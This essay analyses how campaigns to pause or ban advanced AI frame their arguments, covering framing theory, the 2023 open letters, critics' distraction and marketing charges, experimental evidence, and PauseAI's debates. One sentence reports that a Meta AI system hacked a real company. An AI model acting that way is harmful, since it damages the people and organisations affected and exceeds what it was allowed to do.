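# How campaigns to pause or halt AI development frame their case

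## What a pause means and how a campaign frames it

Campaigns to pause or halt AI development try to stop companies from building more capable artificial intelligence, either for a time or for good. Since 2023 they have drawn in street protesters, research institutes, petition sites, a US senator and people who don't want a data centre near their homes. They all want the industry to slow down, but for different reasons. Some think advanced AI could kill everyone. Others worry about their jobs, the water and electricity that data centres use, or what chatbots do to children.

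A campaigner with a clipboard and one minute of a stranger's attention therefore has to decide where to begin. Any of these would do:

- "Companies are racing to build machines smarter than us, and some leading scientists think those machines could wipe us out."
- "Someone is about to offer your boss software that does your job."
- "They want to put a data centre up the road, and your electricity bill will help pay for it."
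- "Chatbots have encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, and your daughter can download one tonight."

The same petition could follow all four. Whether it should is a harder matter, and it depends first on what the petition asks for.

### Several demands under one name

In the strict sense, a pause is a temporary stop to training more capable AI systems, usually until stated conditions are met. Training is the stage at which a company uses large amounts of computing power to produce a model, before anyone outside the company can use it. A marcher in London in November 2026 called for such a pause, an "immediate moratorium" on training larger systems until people can do it safely, Yeni Şafak reported in *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

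A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks, differs from a pause because it has no end date. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put both into one bill in September 2026. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, distinguishes the permanent ban on superintelligence from the temporary pause on advanced AI, which would last until a federal regulator has set safety rules.

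Which systems the ban would cover depends on its wording. The Associated Press story that ran as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. In their own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar set a much lower threshold, writing "match or exceed" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released a model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might already count as artificial general intelligence, or AI at roughly human level. A ban on systems that match people might therefore cover a product already on sale.

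Other campaigners ask for a treaty, which would settle who has to stop but could require either a pause or a ban. The German branch of PauseAI, a protest movement, wants an international agreement that includes the United States and China, as Sonntagsblatt reported in *"PauseAI": Kundgebung fordert Pause bei Entwicklung von KI*. A protester at a San Francisco rally held by another group, Stop the AI Race, explained the reasoning to Agence France-Presse, saying that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI pulls ahead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. That rally called for a treaty to ban superintelligence, as Enikos reported in *«Stop The AI Race»: Συγκέντρωση διαμαρτυρίας στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο*.

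When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centre construction in March 2026, Sanders's office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The pause would be indirect at best, since companies could go on training AI in the data centres they already have. The sponsors were using a construction rule to address a worry about the technology itself. The first finding in the draft text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) concerns expert warnings of catastrophe and does not mention water or power.

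In practice, people combine these demands. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, called in a single sentence for Congress to rein in the AI laboratories, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Michaël Trazzi, who organised a San Francisco protest in March 2026, asked companies to support a pause if the others joined in, but left out the details. Understanding AI, in *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, credited that choice with helping to bring together a larger coalition. About 200 people came, compared with closer to 25 at earlier US protests over AI safety. Leaving out the details only postpones the disagreement, because someone eventually has to specify which systems a pause covers, how long it lasts and who checks compliance.

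The organisations behind these demands have quite different backgrounds. PauseAI, which a software entrepreneur founded in the Netherlands in 2023, and Stop the AI Race exist to campaign for a halt. The Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are research and advocacy bodies from a field that long preferred technical work and quiet persuasion to public protest. General campaign groups such as WeMove Europe have added AI to their other causes. Unions, child-safety advocates and residents' associations joined because of particular grievances, and many of their members have no view about superintelligence.

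### What framing is

Social scientists call the campaigner's choice "framing". *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines this as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them stand out, so as to promote a particular account of the problem, its cause, its morality and its remedy. Entman's example was American news coverage during the cold war. Reporters picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and endorsed US support for the other side. Entman thought what a frame leaves out may guide an audience as much as what it includes.

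Researchers disagree about what "framing" means. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) complained that the concept was arguably less clear than ever, and pointed to a colleague's list of seven competing definitions. For protest movements, the most useful vocabulary comes from sociology. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) divided framing into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and who is to blame for it. Prognostic framing proposes what to do. Motivational framing gives people a reason to take part now.

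The tasks constrain one another. Benford and Snow found some evidence that once a movement has settled on a cause, only certain remedies look reasonable. They also noted that people who agree about a problem may still disagree about what is to blame. Peace groups in the 1980s all feared nuclear war, but they fought bitterly over whether the threat came from moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or the superpowers. The difficulty is worse for people who want AI slowed down, because they don't agree on the problem either.

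*Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) describes frame bridging, in which organisers link two groups that have compatible views but no previous connection. West German activists did this in the late 1980s when they brought together peace, ecology, women's and labour groups to protest against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, the sociologists who studied that campaign, proposed that a frame covering more problems can reach more groups, provided that people can plausibly connect the problems.

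A movement can also widen its message to include other people's concerns, which Benford and Snow call frame extension. They warn that this tends to start quarrels over purity and turf. A broader message is also less clear, and Polletta and Chen (2011), reviewing the research, concluded that clear, focused and coherent frames are more likely to win people over. The Center for AI Safety chose a broad message in 2026. Its petition page, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, lists fake content, artists competing with copies of themselves, scams, deepfakes and children shaped by algorithms, then makes a single demand, for a "global slowdown through international agreements".

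Interpreting the experiments on AI messages also depends on whether they use equivalence framing, which states the same fact in two ways. In the best-known case, which Entman recounts, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same certain option as 400 deaths, 22 percent chose it.

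Emphasis framing changes which fact about an issue comes first. Entman gives the example of a survey on AIDS in which most people supported patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties, but most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. A review cited in Brugman's *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (2025) found that about nine in ten frames tested in political experiments are emphasis frames.

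Nearly every framing choice in the pause debate is also one of emphasis. A campaigner could use equivalence framing by restating computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity as an 80 to 90 percent chance that we survive. But extinction and electricity bills are different facts, and it isn't illogical for a listener to care about one and not the other. This also makes the experiments harder to interpret. If a jobs message beats an extinction message, the reason may be the framing or that people find the claim about jobs more believable.

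### Finishing the four sentences

Go back to the clipboard and let the campaigner use the rest of the minute.

After the extinction opening, the campaigner says that a handful of companies are trying to build AI that nobody knows how to control, and blames those companies and the race between them. The danger lies in a system that does not exist yet and that training would create, so stopping training addresses the cause. The argument is in principle addressed to everyone alive, though Trazzi aimed his March protest at Anthropic's own staff. It also supports more than a pause. If any laboratory anywhere could build the fatal system, one country's pause is too small, and somebody who doubts that superintelligence can ever be safe has no reason to want the stop to be temporary.

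The jobs version has a more immediate culprit, the employer who buys the software, followed by the company that sells it. Its audience is workers and their unions. The most obvious remedies are contract protections, income support, or the sort of tracking of AI job losses that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner have proposed. A training pause is not an obvious remedy, because a firm can replace people with a model that finished training last year. To justify a pause, the campaigner must also argue that the next few models will displace workers faster than they can adapt, and that a delay would give them time. This may well be right, but a campaigner with only a minute to speak has little time left to argue it.

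A campaign focused on a data centre blames a developer, a utility and perhaps a planning board, and addresses the neighbours. They can ask the board to refuse a permit, make the company pay for its own power lines, or seek a moratorium on data centre construction. These complaints have little to do with training, since a data centre that only answers users' questions also needs power and cooling. Understanding AI judged the electricity demand to be real but the complaint about water greatly exaggerated. A construction moratorium could slow training by leaving companies short of computing power, but that is not why the neighbours want one.

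Parents are the natural audience for the child-safety version, which blames a company for giving teenagers a product without adequate safeguards. Age limits, design rules and legal liability all address that complaint, but a pause on training would leave today's chatbots available to teenagers.

A rough test of any of these openings is to suppose that the companies fixed the harm it names but kept training AI models, for example by building their own power plants, keeping children off their products, or paying the workers they displaced. If the campaigner would still ask for a pause, that harm was not their reason for wanting one. Of the four harms, only extinction supports a pause on training by itself, though job loss can support one with an extra step in the argument.

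People who favour the broad approach can reasonably reply that the harms share a cause: companies release powerful systems faster than anyone can check them. WeMove Europe's petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) takes this approach, asking for stronger data protection, legal liability and a temporary pause until companies can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe. If hasty release really is the common cause, requiring proof of safety before building or release would help both the worried parent and the person worried about extinction. But a rule about release can satisfy the parent without stopping any training, and someone who signed because of concerns about a chatbot may be surprised to be counted as a supporter of a treaty on superintelligence. The broad approach may also have a practical drawback, since Benford and Snow's account suggests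 that people trust a movement less when its claims seem to contradict one another.

### Concern, salience, support and action

A campaign's opening sentence can succeed by one measure and fail by another. Concern is whether people think something is bad or dangerous. Salience is how high they rank it among the problems they care about. Policy support is whether they favour a particular policy, and action is whether they sign, donate, write or march. An NBC survey quoted by Understanding AI found that 46 percent of Americans had a negative impression of AI and 26 percent a positive one. This finding is relevant to concern but provides very little evidence about salience, policy support or action.

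Poll results on a policy can depend on how the question is framed, even when it asks about the policy directly. Entman imagined an issue with 40, 50 or 60 percent approval, depending on which of three framings the question used, and saw no neutral way to decide which figure was the public's real opinion. The same doubt applies to any claim that most people want an AI pause.

Far fewer people act for a cause than support it. In a Dutch study described in the textbook chapter *Micromobilization*, Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema found that 74 percent of the people they sampled opposed stationing cruise missiles in the Netherlands, but only 4 percent went to the big demonstration against it. Sympathisers who went had heard from the peace movement, thought the march would have some effect, knew others who were going, and were not kept away by illness or work.

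After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, 13 percent of nearby residents who agreed with a local protest group's aims took part in its activities. When researchers asked the others why they hadn't, the most common answer, given by 26 percent, was that they did not know the group existed. Only 4 percent denied that the problem was serious, so a more frightening leaflet would have recruited very few of them.

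Frightening people may even harm a campaign. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, describes anger as moving people towards protest and fear as holding them back. In his study of migrants, those who felt they could change things were angrier and less afraid. Benford and Snow report something similar from the nuclear disarmament movement, where activists who stressed how severe and urgent the threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it. They overcame this by talking about duty. Campaigns that open with extinction should worry about the same effect, though people may not react to AI as they did to missiles.

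Another handicap is that the risks can seem distant from people's lives. Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, found that messages resonated more with protesters when they touched everyday life and when they blamed a specific person or organisation. A warning about extinction has little to do with everyday life, but it can assign blame if the speaker names a company. In June 2025 the research group Social Change Lab, writing in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, thought AI's risks often felt "too abstract or too distant" and that the field still lacked a galvanising event. The risks have since become somewhat less distant, and by August 2026 WeMove Europe could open its case for a pause with a Meta AI system that had hacked a real company.

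Conversely, a local grievance can produce action without much concern about AI. Klandermans gives the example of a planned waste incinerator, which can turn a neighbourhood's residents into a group with a common interest almost overnight. A data centre could do the same, even among people who don't object to the AI models it runs. People are also more willing to take some actions than others. Across 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, about a quarter of people said they had signed a petition in the past year, while 6 to 7 percent said they had joined a lawful demonstration. A message that persuades someone to sign a petition may do nothing to bring them to a demonstration, especially if nobody they know is going.

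## The open letters of 2023 and the charge that extinction talk distracts

The demand for a pause first reached a wide public in March 2023, through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. The letter, published eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, asked every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about extinction that did not call for a pause or halt. Some people signed both, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the two texts drew somewhat different supporters. Critics have used both as evidence that talk of extinction does harm.

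### Two pages of harms and one sentence about extinction

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is two pages long and never uses the word "extinction". Its argument rests on four questions. The first is "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" and the second is whether to automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". The third is about nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace us, and the fourth is about losing control of civilisation. The first two questions give a reason to sign even to readers who think superintelligence is science fiction.

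"Pause Giant AI Experiments" criticized laboratories for being "locked in an out-of-control race". It called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which outsiders could verify and which would include all the key companies. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules. The letter also proposed government measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, audits, and legal liability for harm.

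The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its short preamble acknowledges a "broad spectrum" of AI risks and explains that people find the most severe ones difficult to raise. The statement was meant to show each worried expert how many others were worried too.

The sentence compares priorities and gives no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sign it as comfortably as someone who put it at 50 percent. The Center was less careful in the headline of its own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which read "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War".

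### What each wording gained and lost

By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu, but hardly anyone from the companies that would have had to pause. The institute's list of prominent signatories has three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

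The May statement had far fewer names, a little over 350, but Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that they included the chief executives of all three companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely, also signed. Musk, Wozniak and Meta's leaders did not. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he had avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would have diluted the message. He described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had admitted their fears only in private.

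Those executives probably cared more that the statement didn't demand a pause than that it was short. OpenAI's Sam Altman had complained that the March letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, observed that the 22-word sentence he later signed is hardly more nuanced, but does drop the call for a pause.

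A signature on the March letter is harder to interpret than one on the statement. For *Why They're Worried*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, and 37 replied. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed anyway because they wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. The respondents' own worries included misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power, and very few mentioned the environment.

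Those 37 people chose to reply, so their answers can't be taken to represent all 27,565 signatories. But the answers are what one would expect from successful coalition framing. The letter let people with different reasons support one demand, even some who did not much want it. The statement has the opposite weakness, because its signatories agreed on the danger but could favour a ban, a licensing scheme or no new law at all. Hendrycks said he hoped the statement would inspire further thought about policy.

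The letter did not make clear which systems the pause would cover. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told Reuters that she could not tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute answered that computing power used in training is a good proxy and that a pause could apply above some threshold, but it didn't propose a number. It also conceded that the governance measures on its list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The pause was therefore too short to complete the work it was meant to allow, and the letter set no condition for extending it.

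Both texts were widely covered in the press. The institute credited its letter with adding to the momentum for action, and noted that UNESCO had used it to press governments on AI ethics. Some of the coverage, though, was about the signatures, because the embargoed letter had leaked and pranksters had added names. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the fake signatories included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The article also reported that the Musk Foundation had been the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, and its statement was short enough for a newspaper to print in full. No pause followed either text. The 2025 call to ban superintelligence was meant to be short and also make a demand.

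### The ethics researchers' reply

The first source in the March letter's footnotes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Mitchell, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major on the risks of ever-larger language models. The four were unhappy with the citation and within days published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023).

They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations and steered the discussion towards imaginary minds. In their view, the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking data, synthetic media reproducing oppression and polluting public information, and power becoming concentrated in a few hands.

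The letter asks about propaganda and says that unelected tech leaders should not make these decisions, so the reply's claim that it addresses "none" of the existing harms is too strong. But the letter doesn't mention anyone who has already been hurt. The reply mentions immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers struggling with their bills. It also asks that these people have a say, whereas the letter calls on laboratories, experts and policymakers.

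The researchers also argued that phrases like "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what the systems can do and make a product sound like an agent, which shifts blame away from the company that built it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. Accusing the industry of building a dangerous mind also makes it look powerful, which is better for business than looking careless.

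The reply's objection to the pause itself should trouble pause campaigners most. The researchers denied that AI development is "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". On this view, a six-month pause affects only the speed of development and leaves the direction to the companies. The researchers wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data, label synthetic media and answer for what their products do, none of which requires stopping a training run. The letter therefore failed to win them over, though they were among the industry's fiercest critics.

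On the same day, in its answers to critics, the institute called present and future harms "not mutually exclusive" and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for action against misleading AI claims. This answers the charge that the institute is indifferent to present harms such as bias, but its letter could still draw attention away from them.

Other critics soon repeated the complaint. A *Nature* editorial of June 2023 called existential risk narratives "fearmongering" and "not constructive". The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the March letter, objected to the editorial in *Big bang, low bar*. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that none of the conditions for an AI catastrophe had materialised, while job displacement and concentrated computing power needed governing immediately. Its evidence ended in 2025, before the hacking incident that opens WeMove Europe's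 petition. The likelihood of extinction is also a separate question from whether talking about it distracts people.

Critics often combine the charge that extinction warnings distract with the charge that they are marketing. The first concerns where attention goes, while the second concerns whom a warning benefits and, usually, why someone gives it. Evidence against one charge therefore does little to weaken the other. A sincerely frightened scientist with nothing to sell could still distract the public, and an executive who gives a warning cynically could accidentally persuade a legislature to regulate the whole industry.

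### The marketing objection

One explanation critics give for why companies warn that their own products might kill people is that the warning makes the products seem powerful, since a system that could end civilisation could presumably also handle routine office work. Meyer thought the May statement's lack of detail attracted executives because it "bigs up the perceived power of the technology" without limiting their future options.

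The other explanation is that companies want to shape the rules. Gizmodo (2023) argued that light-touch regulation would suit AI companies, partly because it would give them something to point to when critics complain. Altman supported government licences for the makers of the most advanced models. Time noted that he called for global rules while pushing back against the European Union's proposed rules.

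Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little support for the first explanation. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but their points can be checked. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both excited investors and frightened researchers. Industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco and energy, have also tended to play down the dangers, and a company that scares the public to sell its products risks prompting calls for regulation.

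The charge of marketing fits the May statement better than the March letter. The March letter told companies to stop making their next product, and their chief executives did not sign it, so it failed as advertising for them. A suspicious reader might still wonder about the motives of Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms. The May statement required nothing of executives, so Altman could sign it and keep training models. His signature is consistent with marketing, but also with sincere worry and a belief that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a competitor.

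Hinton and the academics who signed had no such product to promote, and by 2026 there was better evidence from inside the companies. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that in July about 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter urging the US government to build tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. Asking the government for a way to slow their employers down seems unlikely to help those companies' sales.

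A campaign can best answer the charge that extinction warnings are marketing by attaching a demand that the AI companies would strongly oppose. But the companies would then not sign, and their signatures were most of the reason the May statement made news.

### Testing the distraction hypothesis

People argued for months, without much evidence, about whether talk of extinction distracts from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, then tested this in three preregistered online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments included 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice.

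Participants in the main groups read five news headlines, each with a few lines of introduction. One group read only about AI as a catastrophic risk, another only about its immediate harms, and another only about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the tone constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

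If catastrophe headlines distract people, those who read them should rate the immediate harms lower. These are the effects of the catastrophe headlines, in points on each scale, with the adjusted P value in brackets:

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not comparable | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not comparable | +0.12 (0.22) |
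| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

A P value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines did nothing, and researchers conventionally take anything below 0.05 seriously. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so three or four P values would fall below 0.05 by chance even if no headline affected anyone. They adjusted the values upwards to compensate.

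The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was weaker when the June participants used a ten-point scale (+0.31, adjusted P 0.25). In February the headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harms, the reverse of what the critics feared, though this effect was weaker in June.

In the May experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought the immediate harms would matter less (−0.42), as we would expect if such warnings distract, though the result only just missed the conventional cut-off for statistical significance. There was no such drop in the June experiment, which deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every harm instead of one chosen at random. However, it had no British participants, so it was not an exact repeat. In the body of the paper,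 Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is a fairer summary than their title.

Participants also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they were picturing the end of humanity. Some people may have given high ratings to anything that sounded bad, so comparisons between the scales are risky.

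The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make an ordinary reader stop worrying about bias or job losses. Campaigners who open with extinction therefore probably won't talk anyone out of their other concerns. But salience involves choosing between risks, and a rating scale lets people be very concerned about all of them. The researchers did collect rankings of the risks and ask about a petition, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined a separate question, which harm best moves people to act, with 1,063 respondents.

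The experiment also did not test whether some stories displace others in the news. Participants could read five headlines without giving up five articles about facial recognition, whereas an editor with one slot on the front page has to choose. A single sitting also cannot reproduce years of coverage. Hoes stated the conclusion modestly in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

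### Journalists, funders and legislators

Most of the critics were worried about institutions. Swoboda and colleagues formally set out the distraction argument with four routes: extinction talk attracts hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. A survey of newspaper readers can't measure any of these effects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

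The available counts of news coverage don't show extinction dominating. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted coverage from 27 countries into six kinds of risk. Existential risk ranked fifth, behind societal, legal, cognitive and content-safety risks and ahead of only environmental ones.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. The researchers classed 31 as mainly about short-term risk, 11 as mainly about long-term risk and 32 as not centrally about risk. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT appeared, but short-term warnings increased more. No politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risk. One of the researchers had co-written a piece in February 2023 arguing that scare stories about AI hide the real problems, so a colleague classified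 that one.

These studies make it hard to claim that talk of extinction crowded everything else out of the newspapers. They can't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows how many articles editors would have run about biased software in 2023 without the open letters.

The evidence on funding has the same gap. Swoboda and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which AI ethics organisations kept receiving grants after extinction became news, and public interest in their subjects held steady or grew. But ChatGPT made every AI topic more popular, which could hide some diversion. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that real trade-offs exist. A regulator with a small staff may have to choose between working on discrimination and working on the risk of losing control of AI. Removing bias from training data might be a priority for the first and nearly useless for the second.

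Governments have differed on whether to emphasise existential risk or more immediate harms. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues defend this as natural for an international meeting, much as climate summits don't focus on local air pollution. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. In California in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, then vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he thought it overlooked the dangers of smaller ones.

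## PauseAI and the choice to put extinction first

Around the time of the March 2023 open letter, Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, began coordinating online with others who wanted an international pause on the most powerful AI systems. That group became PauseAI, according to Shaastra's *Pause you leap*. Unlike people who sign an open letter, members of a protest group have to agree on what to print on their leaflets. PauseAI's leaders mostly want a pause because they fear extinction, but people inside the organisation have disagreed about whether to mention extinction first.

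Two organisations share the name PauseAI. PauseAI, often called PauseAI Global, coordinates national groups in more than 15 countries. PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leaders and approach (da Rui and Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, 2026). Its founder, Holly Elmore, had spent a decade as an organiser in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She writes in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that she lost her job because she campaigned for a pause. The two organisations make much the same demand but describe the supporters they want quite differently.

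### Recruit now, persuade later

According to the gateway argument, people recruited over a near-term harm will later come to worry about extinction. The reasoning is that more strangers will stop to talk about jobs or deepfakes than about the end of the world, and that those who join will then spend time with people who fear extinction and adopt their view. Some supporters compare this to veganism, where people who give up meat for the climate often start to care about the animals too.

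Opening with jobs works only if it recruits people and enough of them later come to worry about extinction. Suppose that, out of 1,000 passers-by, 10 would join after hearing about extinction and 50 after hearing about jobs. Opening with jobs then produces more people worried about extinction only if over a fifth of those 50 later come to share that worry.

In mid-2025 a campaigner who had spent about a year at PauseAI Global considering this question explained why they had given up on the gateway argument for recruiting people on grounds other than extinction. They had got the organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. PauseAI also ran a few media campaigns about copyright, which attracted little attention. The campaigner had expected this kind of recruiting to be easier, and had come to think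 that even success would have pointed the movement in the wrong direction.

This is one person's recollection of outreach to one kind of audience, and the campaigner admitted to not knowing why it failed. Not all of the Facebook group's 80,000 members would have seen the post. If 1,000 did, and one in a thousand of those would have joined, PauseAI could have expected one recruit, so getting none would not be very surprising. The artists may also have distrusted an organisation they knew, if at all, for warning about superintelligence. Or they may have noticed that a pause on training would not pay them for the pictures already used to train existing image generators. Nobody posted an extinction message to the same group for comparison, and it might have done just as badly.

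The episode is therefore modest evidence against the first step, at least for artists and copyright. It provides no evidence about the second step, because there were no recruits to persuade. PauseAI could test the second step fairly easily by asking its thousands of supporters what first brought them in and what worries them most now. The survey would miss everyone who joined over copyright and later left, but it would still be better evidence than an analogy with vegans.

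The analogy has a weakness. Someone who stops eating meat for the climate already does nearly everything an animal-welfare campaigner would ask, so adopting the campaigner's reasons would require little change in what they do. But an artist who wins a licensing fee has what she wanted, and to support a pause on training she would have to adopt a new demand as well as a new worry.

The campaigner's new rule was to put extinction first in everything PauseAI does, even when the occasion is something smaller. PauseAI had recently protested against Google DeepMind for breaking commitments it made at an international AI summit in Seoul. The campaigner conceded that whether DeepMind keeps those commitments probably won't decide humanity's future, but the protest was about a recent event that people could check. The placards, speeches and a comic sketch all gave extinction as a main reason to care.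 The campaigner still regarded the protest as a compromise with the news cycle.

Another argument for putting extinction first is that it is more honest. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged people who fear extinction to say so plainly. He thought that listeners notice when a speaker asks for far too little given the danger the speaker fears, and that "people can often tell when you're being fishy". An artist might well feel used if she learned that PauseAI had courted her over copyright to recruit her for a different cause. Campaigners can follow Soares's advice and still be polite and work with allies. They can tell someone what they believe, offer to explain it another day, and cooperate in the meantime where their interests overlap.

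A commenter on his essay cautioned that speaking plainly is different from acting as though the danger were obvious. Acting that way may make people who haven't thought about it before feel that the speaker takes them for idiots.

### A coalition that asks nobody to convert

PauseAI US describes itself as a coalition of people who want to pause the training of the most advanced AI "for whatever reason they may have". Its community includes artists worried about copyright, members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA who want control over their digital likenesses, climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes, and diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries. Most of its leaders say they fear extinction above all.

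This resembles the gateway argument, but it doesn't require anyone in the coalition to change their mind. The actor can still think superintelligence is a fantasy, as long as she thinks companies shouldn't build more powerful models before they understand the ones they have. Supporters of this approach say it makes the feud between AI ethics researchers and people worried about extinction unnecessary, since a pause would help both.

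A pause would not help all members of the coalition equally, and critics have concentrated on that. A pause on training very large models does little about the image generators artists object to, which already exist and are much smaller. A rule about image generators does nothing to prevent extinction. Members could agree on the word "pause" and still split up as soon as a legislator offered one group something it wanted.

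The critics thought the allies' preferred policies could even do harm. Strict copyright rules might suit the largest AI companies, which can afford to buy licences, and hurt small independent research groups that rely on open datasets. One critic drew a comparison with the movement against nuclear technology, which in their view ended up stopping the good things because those were the ones it could stop.

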